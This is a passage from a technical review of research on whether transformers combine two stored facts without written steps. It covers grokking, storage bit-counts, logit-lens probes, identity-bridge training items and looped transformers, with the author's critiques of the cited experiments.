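The 2% is still surprising because Balesni and colleagues got some correct direct answers from Llama 3 8B after putting both facts about a couple in one document, and here both facts are in one sentence. But their model was over sixty times larger and had already been trained on a lot of ordinary text, and either difference could matter.

The three-hop scores are also consistent with recall, since none of the added text states a three-hop fact. But they are weak evidence of it, because models that do combine two facts often need far more training to combine three.

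The paper also reports a lower figure for exposed people. In the best condition, the model answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly when it also got both one-hop parts right, a compositionality gap of 40%. With one-hop recall at 99%, this figure should be almost the same as the 76%, so the two can't come from the same run. For unexposed people, the success rate was 0% in every condition.

A better design would hold back some two-hop facts about exposed people. The pretraining text could state where Marcus's friend was born but never where Marcus's friend works, while still mentioning the employers of other people's friends. A correct answer about her employer then couldn't come from a stored pairing.

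### The loss of single facts

The two-hop text made models worse at recalling single facts about people it didn't cover. One-hop recall for these people fell from 97% to between 37% and 89%. This is partly because each model was trained on 39.3 billion tokens, whatever the mixture, so adding text meant fewer passes through the biographies. Models made about 650 passes without added text, but about 200 when the biographies made up only 30% of the text.

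Fewer passes can't fully explain the losses, which differed greatly even though the share was 30% in every two-hop condition. Recall was about 40% after training with structured records alone, and between 75% and 89% with mixtures that included ordinary sentences. Only the exposed people appear in the records, so the model may have learned a way of looking up facts that worked only for them.

In the condition with all four kinds of two-hop text, recall of the names of friends and enemies fell from about 86% to 60%, while recall of birthdays, birthplaces, fields of study and employers stayed between 88% and 95%. Karmim and colleagues point out that a friend's name is one of a huge number of similar names, whereas a field of study comes from a short list. They label these figures as recall about exposed people, but the average is far below the 99% they give for that group and close to the 82%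 for unexposed people, so the label may be wrong.

If the figures do belong to the unexposed group, the model should have answered about 55% of two-hop questions about attributes correctly (0.60 × 0.91). It answered 1% correctly, so forgotten facts explain only part of the failure. The baseline is the clearest evidence, because there the model knew almost all the facts and still failed.

Updating all the parameters in fine-tuning had an even worse side effect. The model answered 99% of two-hop questions about exposed people, but its one-hop recall for unexposed people fell to 1%. We therefore can't use its failure on two-hop questions about unexposed people to judge whether it can combine facts.

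### Counting what a model has stored

The amount of storage a model needs might show whether it combines facts or recites memorized question-answer pairs, which accuracy alone can't show. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose used this idea in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, with questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?"

They count in bits. Picking one answer out of V equally likely ones takes log₂ V bits, so a fact with 1,024 possible answers takes 10. Earlier research had found that a fully trained transformer stores about two bits of facts per parameter. Suppose there are N people and R relations, and that S is the number of bits needed for all the facts about one person. Apart from a term for the names, which is always the same, a model needs

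- N × S bits to store each fact once,
- 2 × N × S bits to store each fact twice,
- R × N × S bits to store the answer to every two-hop question separately.

In an invented world of 1,024 people, each person has a mother, a boss, a best friend and a neighbour, all drawn at random from the same 1,024. Each fact takes 10 bits and each person has four, so S is 40. Suppose a model needs at least 40,960 parameters to answer every two-hop question correctly.

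| What the model stores | Bits | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact once | 40,960 | 1 |
| Each fact twice | 81,920 | 2 |
| Every two-hop answer | 163,840 | 4 |

Only the middle row agrees with the known limit of two bits per parameter. The model should have needed half as many parameters if it stored each fact once, and twice as many if it stored every answer separately.

Real models are rarely perfect, so the researchers subtract the bits a model is still missing. For example, if a model gives the right two-hop answer a probability of 25%, each hop might contribute 50%, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A probability of 50% leaves one bit missing (−log₂ 0.5 = 1), so the model would hold 9 of the 10 bits in each fact.

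### Why each fact may have to be stored twice

Johnston and his co-authors trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, on worlds of 1,000 to 250,000 people. Each person had 17 relations and four other attributes, and the training data contained ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. When the models answered directly, the measurements fitted storing each fact twice far better than storing it once or memorizing each answer separately. When the models wrote out the bridge entity first, the measurements fitted storing each fact once.

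The explanation is that the model's layers run in a fixed order. Suppose Bob's mother is Alice. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", the model has to identify Alice first, so it needs the fact about her boss in a late layer. To answer "Who is Alice's boss's best friend?", it needs the same fact in an early layer, so it has to store two copies. If it writes down "Alice" before answering the first question, the early copy is enough for both.

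This account predicts which new questions a model can answer. To test this, the researchers removed different parts of the two-hop questions from the training data but kept every fact as a one-hop question. Without written steps, the models answered new questions only if both facts had already appeared in the right position in other two-hop questions.

These results are better evidence than the 76% that models combine facts. The training data omitted the complete questions, but the models could still answer them, so they can't have been reciting stored answers. The tests also separate the effects of a person being missing from each position. Karmim and colleagues' unexposed people are missing from both, so their results can't show which absence causes the failure.

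Models don't always learn to combine facts, even when doing so would save space. With only four relations instead of 17, some small models memorised two-hop answers one by one until they ran out of capacity. They barely learned the single facts and failed on every new question. The researchers suggest that memorising came first because each two-hop answer counted 2.5 times as much as a single fact in the training loss. Once the models were full, learning the single facts would have meant losing answers they had already memorised.

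The formulas also apply to the friend-and-enemy study, which has only two relations. Storing the two-hop answers separately there takes twice as much space as storing the single facts, compared with 17 times as much in the worlds with 17 relations. If the attribute lists are as long as those in the original biography experiments, the answers for all exposed people take up at most about 10 million bits. A model with 124 million parameters could hold roughly 250 million bits, so it had plenty of room to memorise them all, and lack of space would not have pushed it towards combining facts.

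The evidence for two copies is indirect. The method assumes a limit of two bits per parameter, but on one-hop questions the researchers measured about 1.6. Their results for deeper models were less consistent. They also probed for the bridge entity and found it hardly easier to read than any other person related to Bob, even in models that seemed to combine facts. The tests with missing questions are stronger evidence and don't depend on the bit count.

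### Longer chains need far more examples

If a model needs practice in the right position, longer chains should require more of it. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained GPT-2-sized models from scratch on short profiles of invented people and on questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" The profiles contain only single facts, and the test questions don't occur in the training data.

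The larger of their two worlds has 500 people and 20 relations, and the smaller has 250 people and 10 relations. The researchers increased the number of training questions in steps until the model answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly.

| Relations | Hops | Training questions needed | Accuracy | Accuracy one step below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 20,000 | 99.9% | not tested |
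| 20 | 3 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 4 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 4,000 | 99.8% | not tested |
| 10 | 3 | 20,000 | 99.9% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 4 | 80,000 | 96.4% | 9.2% |

With 20 relations, the model needed ten times as many questions for each extra hop. With 10 relations, it needed five times as many for the first extra hop and four times as many again for the second. Yao and colleagues call this exponential growth, which fits the table well, but they tested only three chain lengths and widely spaced numbers of questions. The model may also need fewer questions than the table shows, particularly for two hops, where they didn't try a smaller number.

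The number of possible questions grows even faster. With 20 relations there are 40,000 two-hop questions, 800,000 three-hop questions and 16 million four-hop questions. The model therefore had to see half of the two-hop questions but only an eighth of the four-hop ones, though that eighth is still 2 million questions, a lot of training data for learning about 500 people. The model did generalise, since it answered practically all of the 3,000 test questions, drawn at random from those it had never seen.

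The model needs so many training examples because of the variety of relations rather than the length of the chain. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question and kept all 20 in the other two, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples instead of two million. As they allowed more relations in the first two positions, the number of examples needed rose quickly again.

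Storing facts twice can't explain this growth. The people are arranged in levels, every relation leads from one level to the next, and every question starts at the bottom, so a person's facts always occupy the same position, however long the chain is.

Training on easier questions first cut the number of four-hop questions the model needed from two million to 100,000. The model started with 32,000 two-hop questions, then added 100,000 three-hop questions, and finally the four-hop ones. Mixing the same questions together from the beginning helped much less. Neither a larger model nor pretraining on ordinary text helped, at least up to the largest GPT-2 design tested, which had about 770 million parameters.

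Longer chains also need more layers. In the world with 10 relations, a model with two layers answered 31% of two-hop questions, and one with three layers answered 96%. Three-hop questions needed four layers, and a model with five layers answered 95% of four-hop questions. The researchers swapped internal states between questions and found that the model identifies the people in a chain in order, from the nearest in the early layers to the furthest in the late ones.

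They also prove that depth must eventually grow with the number of hops k:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

L is the number of layers, p the number of bits in each stored number, d the width of the network and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof covers the hardest sets of relations and assumes that the model's attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The formula shows how depth has to scale with the number of hops, but the finding that models need four or five layers comes from the experiments.

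### Whether exposure is necessary

In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, two-hop text about some people didn't help models of about 124 million parameters combine facts about others, whichever of the nine kinds of text the models saw. The paper says its results suggest that exposure to two-hop text in pretraining is necessary for combining facts without written steps, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports.

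Failures in small models are weak evidence of necessity, because an ability can appear only at a larger size. In Allen-Zhu's test with birth years in the prompt, the first sign of two-hop reasoning appeared in models with eight billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Those models were ten times the size of the largest baseline here and were trained on varied web text, whereas the models in the friend-and-enemy study were trained on text about only two relations between people.

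Larger models also provide counterexamples to the necessity claim. Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the creator of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language, although nobody had written a two-hop sentence about her. Its training text may already have used the fact that Martin Odersky created Scala as a second hop. That explanation doesn't work for the invented mayor of Tokyo, because OLMo-7b learned that fact only as a single statement and still ranked the mayor's name higher when it had to be the second hop. Even this partial progress contradicts the claim.

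Even small models can learn to combine facts about people without two-hop text about those people. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), Venuto and Venuto trained a small network on artificial facts, 5% of which never appeared in a two-hop example. The network normally failed to combine these facts. It learned to do so when the training data also presented each fact in the position of a second hop, after a meaningless placeholder. It still needed two-hop examples made from the other 95%, so it needed some practice at combining facts, but not with every fact.

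Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, obtained a similar improvement by training the upper layers further on single facts alone. They also found that, after long enough training, a network could often use a fact as the first hop even if that fact had never appeared in a two-hop example. This conflicts with the finding that both facts need practice in the right position, and it suggests that the second hop is harder.

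The friend-and-enemy study could test this if it included friendships between exposed and unexposed people. Only the second fact in the chain would be unpractised when an exposed person has an unexposed friend, and only the first when the roles are swapped.

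## Why the second fact is not used: transformers trained on artificial facts

The small networks that Zhang and colleagues trained could often use an unpractised fact as the first hop of a question, but almost never as the second. To find out why, researchers replace people and places with arbitrary symbols. A network reads "e17 r4" and has to predict "e902", just as it might read "Mirel, closest friend" and predict "Tovan". A two-hop question adds another relation, so "e17 r4 r9" could stand for "Mirel, closest friend, birthplace", and the answer would be the symbol for Quito, Tovan's birthplace.

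With symbols such as e17, a model can't guess the answer from a name, as it might guess that Giovanni Rossi is Italian. It also can't misread the question, because all questions have the same form. The biggest advantage is that researchers can look for the network's internal representation of Tovan at the same position in every question, because the network has read everything it needs to identify him after "e17 r4". In English, that position changes with the wording.

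The disadvantage is that the network is trained on nothing else. Each fact appears in only one wording, and the network has no other knowledge to connect it to. Training also repeats the data far more often than is normal for a language model. Zhang and colleagues trained for 3.5 million steps, or more than 10,000 passes through 313,600 examples, which took 263 hours on four processors. A two-hop question also starts with exactly the same symbols as a single fact, an overlap that matters here and is rare in English.

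*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* includes one check on this artificiality. The researchers gave each entity a two-part name, like a first name and a surname, and let many entities share each part. The network still learned to combine facts, but took longer.

### Grokking

That 2024 study created the set of artificial facts that later experiments copied. They involve 2,000 entities, which could stand for people, cities or anything else, and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 single facts. The network learns all of them, but 5% (the out-of-distribution facts) never appear in a two-hop training example. The other 38,000 (the in-distribution facts) also appear in 273,600 two-hop examples.

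The network has eight layers and the same design as GPT-2. After about 14,000 training steps, it answered more than 99% of its training examples correctly, but at most 9% of new two-hop questions about in-distribution facts. Experimenters would normally stop there, but the researchers continued for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on the new questions rose to almost 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. On questions that combined two out-of-distribution facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

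The delay depended on the ratio of two-hop examples to in-distribution single facts:

φ = 273,600 / 38,000 = 7.2

With φ = 18, the network answered 97% of the new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. A φ of 18 is close to the maximum of about 19, because each fact leads to an entity with 20 facts of its own, of which 19 on average are in-distribution. Making the world larger at the same ratio did not shorten the delay. The number of combinations each fact takes part in matters much more than the total amount of data.

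The researchers explain this by counting what the network has to store. With N in-distribution facts, a network that memorises stores every fact and every two-hop answer, which is N × (1 + φ) items. A network that combines facts stores each fact at most twice, or 2 × N items. With the numbers above, memorising takes 311,600 items and combining takes at most 76,000. Memorising is faster to learn, but weight decay, which constantly shrinks the network's parameters during training, favours solutions that need less storage. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner.

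By the same count, the Spouses data did little to encourage Llama to combine facts. The 450 couples with solved questions have 900 single facts and 450 two-hop answers, so φ is 0.5. Memorising and combining both take 1,350 items, because to combine facts the model would need to store the 900 facts and a second copy of the 450 birthplaces. Adding more couples wouldn't change this, since each marriage can be combined with only one birthplace.

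Zhang and colleagues estimate that grokking requires a ratio of at least about 5.4. The 2024 study, however, describes the ratio as affecting the speed of grokking, so a lower ratio may only delay it. Zhang and colleagues also cite an estimate of about 0.5 for the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of two-hop questions about real entities. Ordinary text may therefore contain far fewer combinations than these networks need, but one set of questions is a poor sample of the text a language model is trained on.

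### Which of the two facts needs practice

The 2024 study tested out-of-distribution facts only in pairs with each other, so it couldn't show which hop failed. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) added questions that combine an in-distribution fact with an out-of-distribution one, and Zhang and colleagues used the same four tests.

The question "In which city was Mirel's closest friend born?" can illustrate all four. The training data always include the facts that Mirel's closest friend is Tovan and that Tovan was born in Quito. The tests differ in whether each fact also appears in other two-hop examples. The friendship might appear in "What is the job of Mirel's closest friend?" and the birthplace in "In which city was Okke's teacher born?", where Okke's teacher is also Tovan.

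| Test | Friendship in other two-hop examples | Birthplace in other two-hop examples | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | yes | yes | about 100% |
| OI | no | yes | over 80% |
| IO | yes | no | almost 0% |
| OO | no | no | almost 0% |

I stands for in-distribution and O for out-of-distribution, and the first letter refers to the first hop and the second letter to the second. The accuracies come from Zhang and colleagues, who used 3,000 questions for each test except OO, which had 1,987. The network learned to answer the II questions first and the OI questions much later. Ye and colleagues saw the same order, including in a network with 1.5 billion parameters, although that network's OI accuracy fluctuated widely.

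Another experiment by Ye and colleagues shows that a network needs training examples that use a fact as the second hop before it can use the fact that way in new questions. They removed every two-hop example that used certain in-distribution facts as the second hop. In the persona version, the network could still learn Tovan's birthplace as a single fact and use it as a first hop, for instance in "Which river flows through the city where Tovan was born?" But it failed on new questions that needed the birthplace as the second hop, while its accuracy on other questions stayed the same. Among facts that appeared as second hops, the network learned to use the more frequent ones earlier.

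A network trained only on two-hop examples, with no single facts, still learned to answer new II questions, though it took longer.

The networks of Ye and colleagues succeeded on OI questions when 5% or 20% of the facts were out-of-distribution, but not when 50% or 70% were. The friend-and-enemy study left half of its 100,000 people out of the two-hop text, and at that proportion these networks couldn't use an out-of-distribution fact even as a first hop. Adding friendships between exposed and unexposed people would therefore be a fair test only if the exposed group were much larger.

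### The network finds the bridge entity but can't use it

Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the network had computed by each layer. By layer 5 of 8, the state at the first relation ("closest friend") gave the bridge entity, Tovan, a high probability. From layer 6 on, the probability of the final answer rose at the second relation ("birthplace"). So the network makes the first hop in its lower five layers and the second in its upper three.

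However, a network can find the bridge entity, such as Mirel's friend, and still be unable to use it to answer the question. Ye and colleagues examined a network that could already answer II questions but not yet OI questions. The logit lens at layer 5 gave the right bridge entity for 99% of the in-distribution first facts and 81% of the out-of-distribution ones. When the researchers copied the state into another question and let the remaining layers process it, they could read off the right entity in over 98% of cases for both kinds.

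Later, the network changed in how consistently it represented each entity. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave the network the question about Mirel's friend and replaced its layer-5 state for Tovan with one from a different fact, such as "Okke's teacher is Tovan". If the network represents Tovan the same way whichever fact leads to him, it should still answer "Quito".

Early in training, these swaps usually led to a wrong answer. Swaps from in-distribution facts began to give correct answers as accuracy on II questions rose, and swaps from out-of-distribution facts did so later, as accuracy on OI questions rose. Putting random noise in the same place reduced accuracy, which shows that the network was using this state. Ye and colleagues found the same sequence when they measured the cosine similarity between states. The states for one entity became more alike during training, and those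 from out-of-distribution facts became similar last.

This can happen without practice on two-hop questions because the questions overlap with the facts. A transformer's state at any point depends only on the text up to that point. After "Mirel, closest friend", the state is the same whether the text stops there or continues with "birthplace", so training on the single fact shapes the state used to answer the two-hop question. When Ye and colleagues removed the in-distribution single facts from training, the network no longer learned to answer OI questions.

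They call the success on OI questions "illusory" because it depends on this overlap. That seems too harsh, since the network reaches the right answer through the bridge entity on questions it has never seen. But the success may not carry over to English, where "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" and "Who is Russ married to?" share no opening words.

None of this helps with the second fact. The 2024 study found that the network holds both the bridge entity and the second relation at layer 5 even when both facts are out-of-distribution. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on data of the same size. Its ordinary eight-layer transformer found the bridge entity for such questions but never answered them correctly, while a looped version did.

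### What the upper layers learn instead

The 2024 study's explanation was that training leads the network to store a fact in its upper layers only if the fact appears as a second hop. Zhang and colleagues examined what the upper layers learn instead from a fact that never appears as a second hop.

Suppose the network is learning the single fact "Tovan, birthplace: Quito". It reads Tovan's symbol directly, so its lower layers can look up Quito by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn that answer into an output. In the question about Mirel's friend, the lower layers have to find Tovan first. The upper layers then receive Tovan and "birthplace" and have to look up Quito, which training on the single fact never taught them to do.

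Zhang and colleagues tested this in three ways. First, they tried to predict the final state at the last symbol from the state at an earlier layer ℓ, using one matrix W for all facts:

h_final ≈ W × h_ℓ

If the upper layers only convert an answer into its output form, the same matrix should work for every fact, including facts it wasn't fitted on. The prediction from layer 5 was almost perfect for single facts but much worse for two-hop questions, where it improved gradually over the later layers. This fits the explanation, but a poor linear prediction alone doesn't show what the upper layers are doing.

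In the second, more specific test, the researchers prevented the last symbol from drawing on the one before it, in three neighbouring layers at a time. For the single fact, this cuts "birthplace" off from "Tovan". Doing this in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected accuracy, while doing it in the lower layers greatly reduced it. For the two-hop question, it cuts "birthplace" off from the position where the network has worked out Tovan. Doing this in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to almost zero, while doing it in the lower layers barely changed it. The upper layers therefore need the bridge entity for a two-hop question, but they can output a single fact without access to the entity it is about.

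The third test gave the upper layers the missing training. The researchers collected the trained network's internal states for entities and relations from two-hop training examples. For each out-of-distribution fact, they fed the matching pair of states, such as those for Tovan and "birthplace", directly into layer 6 and trained the upper layers to output the answer. They added no two-hop questions about these facts, but accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially. This took 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million for the original training. This test is the strongest of the three because it changes only the suspected cause.

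A comparison task in the 2024 study supports the same conclusion. The network had to answer questions such as "Is Mirel older than Tovan?" These also require two facts, but neither depends on the other, so the network can look up both ages in its lower layers and compare them in its upper layers. After grokking, it succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a comparison. The network could therefore combine two facts, but had difficulty when it had to look up one after the other.

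But layers can't explain every failure of this kind in language models. Some models that know the dates of two events still often fail to say which came first, even though they too could look up both dates at the same time.

### The bridge entity as an output and as an input

Balesni and colleagues speculate that the Spouses results have a related explanation. Hay is an output when a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, but an input when it learns that Hay was born in Showing. To answer the two-hop question directly, the model has to use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second. A representation that is good for producing the word "Hay" may be bad for looking up facts about her.

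In both explanations, the model learns the second fact under conditions that differ from those in the question. Balesni and colleagues attribute the failure to the form in which the model represents the bridge entity, while Zhang and colleagues attribute it to what the upper layers have learned to do with that entity.

Results from transformers trained on artificial facts give some support to the first view. Zhang and colleagues compared the network's layer 5 state for a bridge entity it had worked out with its layer 1 state for the same entity read as a symbol. The average cosine was −0.003, so the two states were practically unrelated. A lookup learned from the symbol can't be expected to work on such a different input.

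But the swaps show that an output can serve as an input. The researchers took the inserted states from single facts such as "Okke's teacher is Tovan", at the point where the network was about to output "Tovan". These states worked well in the second lookup once the upper layers had practised that lookup. So the network has a suitable representation but lacks practice at using it with that particular fact.

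Together, the two explanations may also account for a result that neither storage nor layer order could explain. Balesni and colleagues trained the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24 of Llama, after the layers that held the marriages, and direct answers still failed. This should have helped if the upper layers had lacked only the second fact. But those layers learned the birthplace from the model's state at the word "Hay" and were never trained on its state after "Russ's spouse". Zhang and colleagues trained their upper layers on states that the network had worked out, and their method succeeded. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and data differ in many other ways and the staged training also damaged Llama's recall.

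### Comparison with results from language models

Llama's success with an invented first fact and a real second fact fits the pattern well. The question about the creator of Nadia's favourite programming language is like an OI question, because Nadia's preference is new but Llama's pretraining text probably used the fact about Scala's creator as a second hop. If such training matters, models should do better on real facts that their training text uses in this way more often, as Ye and colleagues found in their artificial network. Balesni and colleagues didn't test this. Too little training of this kind could also explain why Llama failed on most of the questions for which it knew both facts.

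The success also shows that a pretrained model can use a new first fact even when the question opens with different words from the sentence it learned. Llama learned the sentence "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", while the questions began with "Consider the favorite programming language of". Pretraining on varied text seems to provide the consistent representations that the networks trained on artificial facts could build only from matching strings of symbols.

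When both facts are invented, Llama resembles the artificial networks less than its test results suggest. The Spouses test corresponds to an OO question, and Llama failed it as the artificial networks failed theirs. But those networks found the bridge entity, and there is no evidence that Llama did. Even after Balesni and colleagues trained it to represent the spouse at layer 10, it didn't do so on the test questions. They looked at only one layer and one word, so Llama may have represented Hay elsewhere. If it didn't, it failed at the first hop, and an explanation based on the second hop accounts for only part of the failure.

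Feng and colleagues asked OLMo-7b questions about the mayor of Tokyo, and their results are harder to reconcile with the results from artificial facts. As in an IO question, OLMo already knew the first fact and only the second was new. The artificial networks scored almost zero on IO questions, but the invented mayor moved up OLMo's ranking of possible answers.

The two kinds of model seem to store new facts differently, which explains the results better than OLMo's prior knowledge of Tokyo does. The artificial networks also had plenty of practice with each bridge entity, since on average 19 of its 20 facts were in-distribution, but they still couldn't use the remaining one as a second hop. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, fine-tuning also left a copy of the new fact in the late layers, where the model needs it to answer the mayor question. In the artificial networks, the upper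 layers learned only to output an answer that the lower layers had already found. This may come from training on single facts in one fixed form, in which case it isn't a general property of transformers.

The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because Feng and colleagues measured the rank of the right answer, while Zhang and colleagues counted only exact answers. The networks trained on artificial facts could have ranked the right entity well above average on IO questions and still scored zero. Ranking all 2,000 entities for each of those questions would show whether these networks had made the same partial progress.

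## Changes to data and architecture that make combination work

Adding two-hop text helped the friend-and-enemy models only with the people in that text, but some other changes also help with facts that never appear in a two-hop example. These changes either train the network to treat its internal representation of Tovan the same way it treats the word "Tovan", or send the result of the first lookup back to layers that can use it.

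### Teaching the network that Tovan is Tovan

The smallest change is to add one short training item for each bridge entity. If the data contain "Mirel, closest friend: Tovan" and "Tovan, birthplace: Quito", the added item is "Tovan: Tovan". Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) call this an identity bridge in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. It trains the network to produce "Tovan" after reading "Tovan", which the two facts never require because Tovan is an output in one and an input in the other. The item adds no information about friends or birthplaces.

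Lin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on symbols. Unlike the data in the grokking experiments, theirs contained no two-hop examples, only single facts and identity items. To check whether a network connected the two facts, they replaced the word "Tovan" in "Tovan, birthplace" with the network's state after "Mirel, closest friend". A network trained without identity items could not produce "Quito" from that state. With them, it answered almost all two-hop questions correctly in the simplest world, where each person has one friend and each friend one birthplace.

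To explain the effect, they analysed a much simpler network, a single layer that gives all the words in a question equal weight. The network has a row of scores for each input word, with one score for every possible answer. It adds up the rows for the words in the question and picks the answer with the highest total. The numbers below come from a solution in their proof, with persona names added and without the small corrections that vanish as the number of people grows.

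| Input word | Tovan | Quito | Any other friend | Any other city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirel | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tovan | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| closest friend | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| birthplace | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

These scores give the right answer to all three training items. "Tovan" on its own gives Tovan 2 points and Quito 1. "Mirel, closest friend" gives Tovan 1.5 points, and no other answer gets more than 0.5. "Tovan, birthplace" gives Quito 2 points, and no other answer gets more than 1. For the two-hop question, the network adds the rows for "Mirel", "closest friend" and "birthplace". Quito gets 1 point, while Tovan and the cities other than Quito each get 0.5. The network therefore answers correctly, although it never trained on this question.

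The answer depends on the score of 0.5 that links Mirel directly to Quito, which none of the training items requires. The link arises because gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to produce solutions with a small nuclear norm. This norm is lower when the numbers in a table are small and when its rows repeat the same patterns. The identity item and the birthplace together give Tovan's row high scores for both Tovan and Quito, and Mirel's row can then repeat that pattern at half the size. If her score for Quito were 0, each chain would add about 2.8 to the norm rather than 2.5.

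Without the identity item, Tovan's row needs a high score only for Quito and Mirel's only for Tovan, so the two rows have no high score in common. Lin and colleagues prove that the network then fails on every two-hop question. In their proof, the scores for the two relations cancel out and the network outputs "Tovan".

The proofs cover worlds with one relation per hop, and the positive result also requires a large number of people in the world. Both results rely on a technical assumption that excludes solutions of a different form. The results describe the solution with the smallest norm, which training may not reach exactly.

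### The network may still take a shortcut

In the example, the network answers the two-hop question without using Tovan's row, so by the usual definition it takes a shortcut. This shortcut is unusual because no training text pairs Mirel with Quito. The network derived the link from two separate facts during training, not when it answered the question.

Such a direct link stops working when people have more relations. Suppose Mirel also has a teacher and a boss, and the three people were born in three different cities. Her row then has to give high scores to all three cities, and adding the row for "teacher" doesn't help the network choose among them, because teachers as a group come from every city. A network that only adds up scores would get about one question in three right.

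When Lin and colleagues increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine, accuracy fell similarly in the simple network and a standard GPT-2. It also fell in small 12-layer networks built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma models. The researchers conclude that standard transformers use the shortcut too. The similar decline supports this but doesn't prove it, since harder tasks could reduce accuracy for other reasons.

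Accuracy fell less when GPT-2 began training with unusually small parameters or when weight decay was stronger. In those networks, the state after "Mirel, closest friend" also moved closer to the state after "Tovan", as expected if the network identifies Tovan first. The evidence for this shift is weak, because it comes from two-dimensional plots with six samples per setting.

Identity items add only one short line per bridge entity, but the network doesn't learn from them the general rule that everything is identical to itself. When Lin and colleagues removed or corrupted some of the items, accuracy closely matched the share left intact. The items also weren't enough for three-hop questions in the simple network, which could answer them only after it had also trained on two-hop examples.

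### When Mirel comes to resemble Tovan

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) explains the same effect as a form of analogy. If a model learns that chairs and sofas are both for resting and that a sofa is furniture, it may infer that a chair is furniture too. An identity item makes Mirel and Tovan similar in the same way, since "Tovan" is now the right output for both. What the network then learns about Tovan carries over to Mirel.

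They prove this for a network with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. With identity items, the cosine between the network's internal features for Mirel and for Tovan approaches 1, and the network answers every two-hop question correctly. Without them, the cosine approaches 0, and among N possible answers the network's error rate is 1 − 1/N, the same as for random guessing. Experiments with this network and with GPT-2 gave similar results:

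| Network | Training data | Cosine | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | with identity items | 0.91 | 100% |
| One layer | without | 0.01 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 | with identity items | 0.96 | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 | without | 0.02 | 0% |

The proofs assume that the symbols start out as unrelated (orthogonal) vectors with very many dimensions, that the initial parameters and the learning rate are small, and that training adjusts the attention layer first and then the linear layer. For the positive result, the friendships and identity items must also occur more often than the birthplaces. GPT-2 succeeded with ordinary training, which adjusts all layers at once, so the effect doesn't depend on training the layers separately.

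A more serious limitation is that the test question is "Mirel, birthplace", which leaves out "closest friend". In the four-person world, the right answer is Bergen, where Mirel was born, but a network that has come to treat Mirel like Tovan would output Quito. This conflict can't arise in the data of Xu and colleagues, because nobody in Mirel's position has a birthplace of their own. Real personas do, so a mechanism that makes friends resemble each other could mix up facts about them.

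Xu and colleagues describe identity items as necessary for two-hop reasoning in their setting, where the training data contain no two-hop examples. Identity items aren't necessary in general, since the grokking networks learned to combine practised facts without them.

### Do pretrained models need identity items?

Lin and colleagues suggest that language models already acquire something like an identity bridge in pretraining. When prompted to repeat the names of bridge entities, versions of OLMo 2, a pretrained model, did so reliably. But this can't be enough to combine two invented facts, because Llama 3 can presumably repeat "Hay" when prompted and still couldn't give the birthplace of Russ's spouse.

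Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts about real entities and then left the first relation out of the question, as in "the novel was born in the city of". Fine-tuning clearly raised the probability of the author's birthplace when a model could answer the full two-hop question, but only slightly when it couldn't. They take this as evidence of a direct link between novel and city. But a novel's title is also associated with its author, so the model may still have used the author as an intermediate step.

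These models learned only the single facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding identity items would help a language model. Xu and colleagues tested pretrained models with up to eight billion parameters on analogies like the one about chairs and sofas, and found that the order of training mattered. Qwen3-8B drew the right conclusion in 84% of cases when it learned everything together, 75% when it learned the similarities before the categories, and only 34% when one of the two similarity statements came last. If two-hop questions work the same way, a model should learn the friendships and identity items before the birthplaces, or all of them together.

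A direct test would be to add "Hay is Hay" in many wordings to the Spouses data and repeat the original experiment. This would require few resources, and even a small improvement would show up in the loss on shuffled answers.

### Using the same layers twice

Looped transformers need no identity items. They pass their internal state through the same layers more than once, so a fact stored in those layers is available for either hop. If f stands for the whole stack of layers and h for the network's internal state, each pass computes

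h(next) = f(h(current))

On the first pass, the layers process "Mirel, closest friend" and identify Tovan. On the second, they take that result as input and can retrieve his birthplace from the same parameters that store the fact that Tovan was born in Quito. An ordinary transformer would need a second copy of that fact in its upper layers.

This only works if the network's representation of Tovan after the first pass is similar enough to its representation of the word "Tovan". Looping encourages this because the same layers have to process both. Zhang and colleagues compared the network's state for a bridge entity at the start of the second pass with its state just after reading that entity's name. The average cosine similarity was 0.81, compared with about zero in the ordinary network.

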